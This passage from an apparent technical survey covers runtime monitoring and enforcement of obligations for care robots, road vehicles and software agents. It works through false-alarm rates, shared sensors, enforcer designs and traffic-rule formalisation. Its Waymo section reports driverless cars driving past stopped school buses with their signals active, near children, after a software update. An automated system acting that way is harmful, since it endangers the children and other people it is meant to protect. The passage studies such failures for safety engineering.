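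Late data are easier to deal with than lost data, as long as the monitor doesn't give a verdict too early. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a third truth value where the monitor lacks information, so that it can reach sound verdicts when messages are delayed or lost. The paper's prototype handled hundreds of events per second with messages out of order. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) notes that receiving messages out of order can change verdicts even if every message arrives.

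The effect of noise depends on the rule. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines a logic for working out which requirements are immune to which kinds of noise (loss, reordering, corruption and repetition). If the rule is that a call must follow every fall, recording the same fall twice does no harm as long as the call comes after both entries. But if the fall and the call swap places in the log, the rule appears to have been broken because no call follows the fall. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, for example, sometimes arrive out of order.

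Records can also contradict each other. For example, the robot's log may contain a call that the support centre's log lacks. This mismatch suggests either a failed connection or a faulty log, and choosing one log by default would hide it. Kekatos and colleagues mark a verdict as "degraded" when two records of the order of events conflict, and a monitor could treat conflicting call logs the same way.

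A verdict of "unknown" is more useful if it comes with a question that someone can answer. Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, distinguish strong compliance from conditional compliance, which allows for events missing from the log. A monitor could report that the robot complied if it made a call between 12:00 and 12:04, and a carer could check this with the support centre. A monitor could also estimate the probability of compliance. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes earlier work by Scott Stoller and colleagues, who used a statistical model of a program to fill gaps in its trace and calculate how likely the program was to have met a requirement.

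A monitor cannot tell two situations apart by any calculation if they produce identical observations. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a result of this kind for safe and unsafe states, and notes that a system can still limit itself to actions that are acceptable in both. For example, if the robot can't tell whether a resident has fallen or is stretching on the floor, it can ask "Are you okay?" The question is acceptable in both cases, and the answer may provide the missing information.

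### How many warnings are wrong

Many monitors will rely on a detector instead of numbered logs. The detector will recognise actions from sensor data and sometimes make mistakes. Dastani and colleagues suggest that recognising actions is harder than monitoring states.

Suppose a care home's robots have 1,000 obligations a day and omit 10 of them. The detector misses 2% of the actions the robots perform and reports 1% of the omitted ones as performed. The monitor senses every trigger correctly.

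- The robots perform 990 actions. The detector overlooks 2% of them, which gives 19.8 false alarms.
- They omit 10 actions. The detector correctly finds no action in 99% of these cases, which gives 9.9 true alarms.

The monitor issues about 30 warnings a day, and two in three are false, although the detector is right at least 98% of the time. Performed actions outnumber omitted ones by 99 to 1, so the detector's small error rate on performed actions produces more false warnings than there are real omissions.

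In general, let p be the share of obligations that the robots omit, m the share of performed actions that the detector overlooks, and w the share of omitted actions that it wrongly reports as performed. The share of warnings that are false is:

m(1 − p) / [m(1 − p) + (1 − w)p]

| Omissions per 1,000 | Performed actions overlooked | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of warnings that are false |
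|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 19.8 | 9.9 | 67% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 2% | 18.0 | 99.0 | 15% |
| 1 | 2% | 20.0 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

About half the warnings are false when the detector overlooks performed actions as often as the robots omit them. If engineers make the robots ten times more reliable without improving the detector, the share of false warnings rises from 67% to 95%. Staff would then have good reason to trust the robots more and the monitor less. Eliminating the other error (w = 0) would hardly change the share.

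Many detectors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold for a warning. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how this choice affected a monitor of software agents. With a strict threshold, every warning was right, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. With a looser one, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its warnings were right. Where failures are rarer than in the test data, a smaller share of the warnings would be right at the looser threshold.

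Engineers can also choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on one kind of error. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses recordings of successful robot runs to limit the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run, if the new runs resemble the recorded ones. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) instead limits how often the monitor fails to recognise a condition. Limiting the chance of a false alarm doesn't limit the share of warnings that are false. In the care home, a limit of 1% per performed action would still allow 10 false alarms a day, as many as the true alarms.

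To estimate any of these rates, the team needs a source of truth other than the detector. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about false alarms, and warns against counting an alarm as false when someone intervened and prevented the failure.

### Sharing sensors with the robot

A second detector can reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the monitor warns only if neither detects the action. Both then miss a performed action 0.04% of the time. The care home gets about 0.4 false alarms and 9.8 true ones a day, so 4% of warnings are wrong.

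But suppose half of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as a dirty lens on the camera they share. About 1% of performed actions then escape both detectors, and roughly half the warnings are wrong again. A better algorithm would not help, because its images would come through the same dirty lens.

Sharing is more harmful when the robot and its monitor use the same detector for triggers. Suppose 1,000 situations a day call for an action, and the detector misses 5% of them. The robot does nothing in those 50 situations and the monitor infers no obligation, so all 50 omissions go unreported. If the monitor used a separate detector that also missed 5%, but independently, it would report 47 or 48 of them.

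A monitor that shares the robot's sensors can still catch errors in the robot's decisions, such as putting dinner before an emergency, but it cannot detect what those sensors miss. The same is true of the guardrails that Calinescu and colleagues describe, because they rely on the robot's own perceptions.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists sensors, clocks and the system's internal model of its surroundings among the things that monitors and planners may share, and recommends stating explicitly which parts are independent. Kekatos and colleagues make the clock independent by keeping it with the monitor. If the monitored machine supplies the clock signal, anything that silences the machine also stops the clock, so the monitor never registers that the deadline has passed.

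Independent observation can be easy when an action leaves a record elsewhere. The support centre already logs incoming calls, and a contact sensor on a window frame can confirm that the window opened. Triggers such as falls are harder to observe because they can happen anywhere, including in bedrooms and bathrooms, where a camera would also intrude on residents' privacy. Putting the monitor on a separate server also carries risks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information and interrupted service among the ways monitors fail, and advises keeping safety-critical protection on the machine itself.

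Engineers with a limited budget have to choose what the monitor observes. Alechina and colleagues give the example of choosing between a few accurate speed cameras on a motorway and a larger number of cheaper, less accurate ones. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) instead schedules sensor readings to reduce the monitor's uncertainty about the near future.

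Random spot checks are simpler still. If an independent observer checks one obligation in five, a robot that keeps omitting the same duty has an 89% chance of being caught at least once in ten omissions. But if the robot fails to respond to a person's fall just once, the observer has an 80% chance of missing it.

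## What happens after a warning

A correct warning is useless until a person or program responds to it. The table lists the possible responses when a care robot has not called emergency support after a fall, ordered from least to most intervention.

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Write a log entry | Storage, an accurate clock and someone who reads the log | The user gets no help at the time |
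| Tell an operator | A person who is free and can act in time | The operator is busy or no longer believes the warnings |
| Remind the robot's control software | Software that is still running and accepts reminders | The fault behind the omission also defeats the reminder |
| Demand the action | Authority to override the current task, and a robot that is able to act | The action comes too late, or happens twice |
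| Switch to a safe mode | A state in which the robot can safely remain | The robot stops, but nobody has called for help |

Safe modes suit robots whose movement is the main danger. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. If the robot loses track of the user, it must stop moving immediately, so stopping is itself the obligation. Another requirement is that when a task fails or takes too long, the robot must pause, then inform the user and ask for input before it continues.

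### How people respond to frequent false alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested how often people respond to unreliable alarms. Participants worked on a task while alarms went off, and either a quarter, half or three quarters of the alarms were true. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

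In the care home described earlier, about 10 of the 30 daily warnings are real. Staff who behaved like those participants would respond to one warning in three. If they couldn't tell which warnings were real, about 7 of the 10 real omissions would get no response.

For a 2015 study of patient-monitor alarms, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital. They found that 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Here too, nurses responded more slowly when there had been more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so heavy workloads may explain part of the delay.

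One remedy is to check a warning automatically before it reaches anyone. For a missing emergency call, the monitor could query the support centre's call log and alert a carer only if that log has no call either. The check has to be quick, because the user may still be on the floor.

### Why causing an action is harder than blocking one

An enforcer can uphold a prohibition by withholding a command. *Monitoring ROS2* describes a tool called ROSMonitoring that can withhold messages between parts of a robot's software. If the robot is forbidden to open a window, the tool can keep the window shut by withholding the command to open it, and it needs no information about how the robot opens windows.

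If the robot has not called for help, the enforcer has no command to block, so it has to make the call happen, which means determining whom to call and what to report. The robot needs a working phone and must be free to act. If it is carrying a pan of boiling water, it should put the pan down first. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore require a system to be in a *quiescent* state, in which it can safely change its behaviour, before an enforcer redirects it.

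The action also has to be useful when it happens. A late call is still much better than none, but waking a patient for lunch is pointless once lunch has ended. By the time a monitor reports a missing call, the omission has already happened, so the enforcer has to step in before the deadline to prevent it. If placing a call takes 20 seconds, the enforcer must step in no later than 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the fall. Stepping in earlier leaves more margin but also overrides robots that were about to call anyway.

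False alarms also become more harmful when a monitor can enforce obligations. If the log loses the record of a call, a monitor that only reports will waste a carer's time, whereas one that enforces will make the robot call again. A second call is a nuisance, but a second dose of medicine could harm the patient.

The dressing robot's requirements show how much depends on timing. After merging duplicates, Chakraborty and colleagues had 117 distinct requirements.

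- 44 require a response "immediately". By the time a monitor reports the violation, the only moment at which the robot could have complied has passed.
- 38 require one thing "before" another. For example, the robot must validate an item before it confirms that it has found the right garment. An enforcer can withhold the confirmation until the validation has taken place.
- 10 set a time limit with "within", which leaves time to intervene.

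The "before" requirements are useful because an enforcer can respond to a missing action by blocking a later one. But blocking doesn't make the robot validate anything, so the robot may wait indefinitely unless someone is told.

An enforcer also inherits any conflicts in its rules. One of the dressing robot's requirements was to confirm a command immediately if the command was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it, in certain conditions, to use several means of communication, such as speech and a screen, before confirming. An enforcer could therefore have to make the robot both confirm at once and wait. The team proposed a revised rule but did not report whether it removed every conflict.

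### Which rules an enforcer can guarantee

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied enforcers that watch a program and halt it before it breaks a rule. They can enforce only *safety properties*, rules for which every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. The four-minute rule is a safety property, but halting the robot would not enforce it, because the four minutes would still run out.

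*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), by David Basin and colleagues, separates the events that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Blocking can enforce a rule only if the enforcer never reaches a point where an event it can't prevent would break the rule. After a fall, the passing of time can break the four-minute rule, so blocking alone can't enforce it.

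The enforcer must therefore be able to add actions. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described such enforcers as *edit automata* in 2005. An edit automaton can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, but only when the program attempts its next action. A robot that freezes after a fall attempts nothing, so the automaton would not insert the call.

*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), by François Hublet and colleagues, describes a proactive enforcer, which can cause an action as time passes even if the system does nothing. The user specifies which events the enforcer can cause, which it can suppress and which it can only observe. The tool, WhyEnf, then accepts rules from a class for which its method is proved to work. The team tried it on data-protection rules.

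An enforcer on the care robot could make it place a call or stop it from opening a window, but could only observe a fall. It could enforce a rule that the robot must remind a patient to eat, but not a rule that the patient must eat. It could make the robot ask whether the user agrees to an emergency call, but could not answer for the user.

The guarantee assumes that an action happens whenever the enforcer commands it. That is reasonable for deleting a database record, but a robot may be unable to carry out a command because a phone has no signal or a door is jammed.

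### The parts of SLEEC@run.time

SLEEC@run.time is the enforcer that De Sanctis and colleagues built for the rehabilitation robot. It runs beside the robot's own software in a loop:

1. The Monitor reads the robot's sensors through the robot's existing interfaces and converts the readings into the conditions that the rules use. For instance, 26 degrees or more becomes "the room is too warm".
2. When a condition changes, the Enforcer sends the new conditions to a rule model, which runs on a separate server called ASMETA. The model is an *abstract state machine*, a program made of if-then updates that can take effect simultaneously.
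3. The model clears the previous obligations, evaluates all the rules in parallel and returns the obligations that now apply, with any delay or deadline.
4. The Executor translates each obligation into tasks. It sends these to the robot's behaviour manager, which schedules the robot's work and puts the new tasks ahead of those already planned.

For example, if a patient stops exercising after too few repetitions, the Monitor reports both conditions, the model returns the obligation to encourage the patient, and the Executor sends the robot a request to speak.

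The rules are separate from the robot's control software, so an administrator can upload a new rule model while the robot is running. This would let a centre adapt the rules to a particular patient without reprogramming the robot.

SLEEC@run.time demands an action as soon as the conditions for it hold, without waiting to see whether the robot acts by itself. This gives the robot as much time as possible to respond, but nothing in the loop checks whether the robot then performs the action. De Sanctis and colleagues recognise that a robot may fail to fulfil an obligation it has received. A separate omission monitor could detect this by checking that each demand leads to an observed action.

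Misreading a rule also has greater consequences when a system enforces the rule than when it only monitors compliance. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to the firefighting drone, with nested exceptions. In the earlier case of high heat with nobody nearby, the paper's rule model would make the drone sound the missing alarm instead of just reporting the omission.

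### What the trials measured

The main trial used 750 test cases with random values for the conditions in the robot's nine rules. A TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, ran a program that simulated the sensors and the robot's responses. The enforcement software ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. In all 750 cases, the obligations that reached the simulated robot matched the expected ones.

This result shows that the rule model and the software around it reliably follow the chosen semantics. There were no errors in 750 random cases, so an error rate above about 0.4% on similar cases is unlikely. But the test program supplied every condition correctly and carried out every task, so the score does not measure whether a real robot would recognise that a patient is in pain or reach the nurse, and it does not validate the rules.

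The team also measured the delay between a change in conditions and the robot receiving the resulting obligation. All times are in milliseconds.

| | Mean | 99% of cases took at most | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model | 1.68 | 8 | 64 |
| Enforcer, including the rule model | 43.6 | 56 | 297 |
| Whole enforcement system | 76.1 | 93 | 104 |

The Enforcer's longest time exceeds that of the whole system because the last row counts only cases in which the robot received an obligation, and many updates produced none. The rule model accounts for about 2% of the average delay. Most of the rest comes from passing data between programs, so a faster rule engine would hardly reduce it.

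A delay of 76 milliseconds is negligible for encouraging a patient or calling a nurse. It could matter for the dressing robot, whose arm would travel about 2 centimetres in that time at 25 centimetres per second. Recognising the situation and carrying out the action would take more time. The paper also reports a mean of 0.113 milliseconds on a laptop, which is probably a misprint because it is less than the rule model alone took on the workstation.

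To test larger rule sets, the team generated 110, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, counting the default as a clause. They ran 50 cases on each. The rule model's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for around half of the rule sets, including those with 60 rules of four to six clauses each.

Realistic rule sets are much smaller. The model took about 3 milliseconds on a synthetic set similar in size to the rehabilitation rules, and about 15 milliseconds on one similar in size to the rules for an automated car. The car's 39 rules were the largest published set the team considered. The slowest runs tended to come just after the server started, so an operator could run a few dummy cases before putting the robot into service.

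### The trial on a real robot

De Sanctis and colleagues also connected the system to ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. They packaged some of ARI's abilities, such as greeting someone or displaying an exercise, as modules that the Executor could trigger. They tested the rule about a patient who is not exercising. ARI displayed an exercise when the default obligation applied. If the patient had already been encouraged, the exception applied and ARI asked on its screen how to proceed.

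This shows that the enforcer can control a real robot, but the paper reports no success rate and no trial with patients. The prototype also still lacks time limits, so it could not enforce the five-minute deadline for waking a patient.

The team also acknowledges that they tested one deployment in a controlled environment and that their rules may miss situations that matter. They plan to try other rule sets and to run the enforcer on computers closer to the robot. The Wi-Fi link in the tested setup is another weakness, since a lost connection would cut the robot off from its enforcer.

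### Attaching a monitor through ROS 2

Many robots run on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Its programs, called *nodes*, exchange messages over named channels called *topics*. A monitor is easy to add because it can run as a new node and subscribe to existing topics without changes to the rest of the robot's software.

NASA's tools can generate such a node from a written requirement. In FRET's restricted English, the emergency rule, leaving out the user's consent, could read "Upon fall the robot shall within 4 minutes satisfy call_support". FRET translates this requirement into a temporal formula about the past. Ogma converts the formula into a specification for Copilot, a monitoring language, and Copilot compiles it to C code with predictable running time. Ogma then wraps the code in a ROS 2 node, using a file where the engineer has listed the topic for each variable.

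Engineers can also use the same requirements before deployment. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes FRET's export to CoCoSpec, a format that the model checker Kind 2 can verify.

*Monitoring ROS2* illustrates the process with a drone flying in high wind. If a motor draws too much current for 10 seconds in such wind, the current must fall to an acceptable level within another 10 seconds. The generated node publishes a message when the requirement is violated, and a second node writes the violation to the log. Neither node intervenes, but an engineer can use the logging node as a starting point for one that does.

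In the 2022 version, three details matter for omissions:

- The node sends an empty message for a violation and nothing otherwise. A crashed monitor therefore looks exactly like a robot that is obeying its rules. A regular "still running" message would distinguish them.
- The node runs its checks only when new data arrive, so it can miss deadlines that pass in silence, like the monitors without a clock described earlier. The developers planned to add checks at fixed times.
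- The formulas count time in steps, and every incoming message causes a step. If each step stands for a second and two topics each publish once a second, a ten-second limit would expire after five seconds.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain that "immediately" in FRET requires the response at the same logical time point as the trigger, which does not mean that the physical robot reacts with no delay. If a monitor checks a hundred times a second, a robot that needs a fifth of a second to stop will violate the requirement every time. The engineer can avoid this by using longer time steps or replacing "immediately" with a short time limit.

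### Monitoring on small devices

A drone or a small care device may have only a microcontroller, with no operating system and very little memory. R2U2, a monitor developed at Iowa State University, is designed for such hardware. At the formal methods conference NFM 2026, Alexis Aurandt, Christopher Johannsen and colleagues presented a link from FRET to R2U2 that lets engineers start from requirements written in restricted English.

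R2U2 uses a temporal logic in which every operator has a time limit, so it can't accept an open-ended "eventually". Three of the dressing robot's 117 requirements use "eventually", and another four specify no timing, which FRET treats as "eventually". These seven would each need a time limit. The limit could be the length of the whole mission, but the monitor might then not report an omission until the mission ended.

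R2U2 outputs true verdicts as well as false ones. A line such as "0:7,T" means formula 0 was true up to time step 7. The monitor combines consecutive equal verdicts where it can, which keeps the output short. If verdicts stop arriving, the receiving software can treat this as a fault.

Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, rewrote the R2U2 runtime monitor in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. They ran it on a 48 MHz microcontroller with 48 KB of working memory. Checking 22 requirements for a small satellite's power system took 5.4 milliseconds per time step, and checking 16 requirements for a rocket's braking system took 2.5 milliseconds. These times exclude sensing and response.

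R2U2 reads its requirements as data, so an engineer can change them without recompiling the monitor. Copilot instead generates new C code for each set of requirements, and a separate tool can prove that each compiled monitor matches its specification. R2U2's developers need to verify one program that handles any specification.

Aurandt and colleagues found errors in the runtime monitor R2U2. In an earlier published algorithm, a queue with room for one result always appeared empty, so the monitor could never read that result. Later versions hid part of the problem by making every queue two entries longer than necessary. The team corrected the algorithm, wrote proofs for all of R2U2's built-in operators and used a verification tool to check the code of 25 of them. The tool could not handle some parts of the program, including decimal arithmetic, so they also relied on testing.

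## Monitoring the duties of road vehicles

Traffic law contains many duties that a driver breaks by failing to act. A monitor for four of the most familiar of these duties would need the following.

| Duty | What the wording leaves open | What the monitor has to sense |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a school bus | How slow counts as stopped | The bus, its signals and the car's own speed |
| Yield at a junction | How closely a car may pass in front of another | The other car's path and speed |
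| Keep a safe gap | How long a "safe" gap is | The distance and both cars' speeds |
| Signal before turning | How early to signal | The indicator and the turn |

### From the law to a checkable rule

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) summarises the duty in Texas: drivers break the law if they fail "to stop or remain stopped" when approaching a stopped school bus that displays its stop signals. These signals are flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from the side of the bus. The summary contains two requirements:

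signals_on ∧ reaches_bus → has_stopped

signals_on ∧ has_stopped → ¬moving

Here has_stopped means that the car has come to a halt for this bus. The deadline in the first formula is a place, not a time, because the car may keep rolling until it reaches the bus. The second formula is a prohibition on moving off, although most people would describe a breach of it as a failure to stay stopped. It is easier to enforce than the first because it is a prohibition.

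The symbols in these formulas still need definitions. Speed sensors rarely read exactly zero, so has_stopped needs a threshold. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported that on 22 September 2025 one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded while the stop arm was still out. For that car, has_stopped would be false with a threshold of 1 mph but true with a threshold of 6 mph, which would also let a car creep past the bus at a steady 5 mph without breaking either formula. The first formula also needs an exception for a car that is too close to stop in time when the signals come on.

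A duty to act "as soon as possible" needs a time limit before a monitor can check it. If neither the law nor a court has set one, the engineers who write the monitor choose it. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues kept this kind of choice separate from the rule. They first wrote each rule with abstract terms such as "safe distance", then defined the terms precisely and used a proof assistant to verify the definitions and generate monitoring code.

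Later teams took more of the content of their rules from legal sources. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew on German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, similarly studied the law for dual carriageways and tested their rules on a public dataset. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

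### Running the rules over driving data

Running a red light is an omission, because the driver fails to stop. *SinD 2.0* (2026) applies rules to drone recordings of Chinese intersections and finds a red-light violation rate of 18.06% for motor vehicles at one junction in Chongqing. For bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles, the highest rate is 41.71%, in Tianjin.

Rates like these depend on knowing the colour of the light. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) examines nine-second clips from Waymo's public driving data. In the original data, at least one vehicle appeared to run a red light in 15.7% of the clips with traffic lights. After the researchers re-estimated the signals, the figure fell to 2.9%. Most of the apparent omissions were therefore probably errors in the recorded trigger, the red light, rather than failures to stop. The researchers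 assumed that drivers rarely run red lights and treated the low rate as evidence that their corrections were right, so using the 2.9% as evidence of how rarely drivers run them would be circular.

According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a planner, the software that chooses a car's path, can score almost perfectly on standard driving benchmarks while systematically breaking traffic rules. The usual scores cover things like collisions, efficiency and reaching the destination. The new benchmark adds automatic checks of sign compliance in 29 types of scenario. If a car crashes or gets stuck before finishing a manoeuvre, its compliance can't be judged, so the main score combines compliance with reaching the destination. A planner therefore gets no credit for avoiding violations by staying still.

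Some evaluators include a rule for a duty but cannot detect when the duty is omitted. The 25 rules in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) include exact limits for passenger comfort, such as a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, but the yielding rule is a rough heuristic based on proximity and speed. The turn-signal rule uses the car's rate of turning as a stand-in and can never register a violation, so the absence of recorded violations is not evidence that the car signalled.

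Simulation lets researchers provoke violations. *FixDrive* (2025) checks simulated drives against Chinese and Singaporean traffic laws, written in a temporal logic that can refer to measured quantities such as speed. *ROMAN* (2026) compares tools that generate difficult traffic situations. More than ten violations occurred in 9% of its own scenarios, compared with 5% and 0% for two older tools. These percentages measure how well the tools provoke violations, not how often a car would break the law in ordinary traffic.

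Writing the rules by hand takes a lot of work, so *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive them from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and sorts the results into mandatory and prohibited behaviour. The model first matches each provision to the road situations in which it applies, using a fixed set of labels.

| Method | Share of correct labels found | Share of assigned labels that were correct |
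|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 39.0% | 87.3% |
| New method | 95.3% | 76.3% |

If the model misses a label, the monitor could fail to infer a duty, and a wrong label could cause a false alarm. Fine-tuning looks best in the last column but would be the worst choice for detecting omissions. The team also built an onboard monitor for field tests. They scored the derived requirements by how closely the wording matched a human-written version, which is a weak check for legal duties because "must stop" and "must not stop" are nearly the same text.

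### Does an obligation need its own logic?

Many of these rule sets use temporal logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argue that temporal logic alone is inadequate for obligations. If an engineer writes "the car ought to stay in its lane" as G stay_in_lane ("always stay in lane"), the formula implies that the car is in its lane now. But cars sometimes fail to do what they ought to. If the car has left its lane, the formula contradicts the facts, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the formula can't help work out what the car should do next.

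They propose *dominance act utilitarianism* (DAU), a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. It derives obligations from the choices available:

1. The possible futures form a branching tree. Each complete path through the tree is a *history* and has a numerical value.
2. An action rules out some histories and leaves others possible.
3. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other drivers do. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
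4. The car ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A.

With K for an action and |A| for the set of histories in which A is true, the last step is:

the car ought to ensure A if and only if K ⊆ |A| for every optimal K

A car behind a slower one can stay there or overtake in the opposite lane and risk a head-on collision. Staying has the higher value, so the car ought not to change lanes. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it returns. It therefore acquires a fallback obligation, which nobody had to write, to get back into its lane within two time steps.

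Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried DAU on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. If every car followed them, the rules are supposed to prevent all accidents. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, revised the analysis and reported several problems:

- One RSS rule is that right-of-way is given, not taken. An obvious formalisation requires each car to ensure that it proceeds only if everyone else has yielded. A car sliding on a wet road cannot avoid proceeding, so its remaining obligation is to make everyone else yield. A better version requires a car to hold back unless it has been granted right-of-way.
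- If nobody takes right-of-way, traffic can come to a standstill. Someone must therefore receive it, and this duty belongs to the drivers as a group. In a standoff, a monitor could report that the group had omitted its duty but not which car was at fault.
- RSS holds a car responsible only for accidents that involve it. A car that brakes repeatedly could cause a crash between two cars behind it without breaking the rules.

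RSS has a rule against waiting for a perfect gap before changing lanes. The 2020 paper formalises this rule as an obligation, while the 2021 paper formalises it as a permission to be assertive. Only a monitor based on the 2020 version could report an omission when a car waits for a perfect gap.

These findings are useful, but the third doesn't depend on DAU. It is a case of insufficiency, like the gaps that LEGOS-SLEEC finds, and a search in temporal logic could reveal it too.

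The main argument also has a good reply. A monitor tests its formula against the trace and detects a violation when the result is false. It does not depend on the formula being true, so the inference from "always" to "now" does no harm. Engineers can write a separate formula for each fallback obligation, as with the rule about waking a patient at mealtime. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a person has to write such rules, but a person also has to assign the values in DAU, and traffic law is already written as rules.

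DAU can also produce obligations that are poorly suited to monitoring. In the overtaking example, a limit on the motor's energy use could become an obligation only because the optimal action guarantees it. Once a rear-end collision is inevitable, the obligation to avoid it lapses, whereas the collision would still violate a temporal formula. Shea-Blymyer acknowledges in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (2021) that DAU handles impossible obligations and true dilemmas poorly.

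So temporal logic seems sufficient for monitoring a vehicle. DAU is more useful during design, when engineers need to distinguish what a car can do from what it ought to do. The paper's algorithm checks whether a system *has* an obligation, not whether the system fulfils that obligation.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with no safety operator approached a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

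Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved on. In SLEEC terms, the duty to make way needed an exception for a school bus with active signals.

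Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. But the incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to the NTSB, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

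NHTSA is still examining whether the recall fixed the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry began on 9 November 2026 and covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The article lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, although Education Week (2026) had already reported 23 in Austin in January.

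Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the violations have stopped, because a citation requires someone to notice and report the car. The first known event in Waymo's chronology led to no citation. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars also failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

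An omission monitor would have needed different information in the two cases. In autumn 2025, the cars were already yielding to the buses, so their own perception probably supplied enough information. Even with shared sensors, a monitor could have detected the violation from the active signals and the car's speed, as long as its rules did not also put making way first.

The warning would have come as the car moved off. If the car had stopped 10 metres from the bus and accelerated at 1.5 metres per second squared, it would have reached the bus in about 3.7 seconds. That is very little time for a remote operator to understand the situation, but enough for software to brake again. An enforcer that checked the command before the car moved could have prevented the violation.

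In January, the car's perception system was uncertain about the signals. A monitor with the same perception would have had to return "unknown", and if it had accepted the assistant's answer, it would have inferred no obligation. The monitor needed an independent source, such as a radio message from the bus whenever the stop arm was out. Without one, the car could have waited until the bus drove away. That policy would sometimes hold up traffic, which the feature behind the earlier fault was meant to avoid.

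A warning that comes too late to prevent one violation can still help prevent later ones. Waymo's field monitoring identified the event of 22 September, but the company did not approve the software fix until 30 October, 38 days later. Waymo could have found the pattern sooner with a monitor that logged every car moving off in front of a bus's active signals. After the update, it could have used the same log to check within weeks whether the fix had worked. NHTSA was still trying to establish this a year later.

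## Monitoring the duties of software agents

A software agent built on a language model acts by calling *tools*, which are programs that do things such as send emails, move money or delete files. Each call consists of the tool's name and its inputs, such as the file to delete. The software that carries out the calls can log every one exactly, so the closed-world assumption is much safer here than for a robot whose actions the monitor has to recognise from video.

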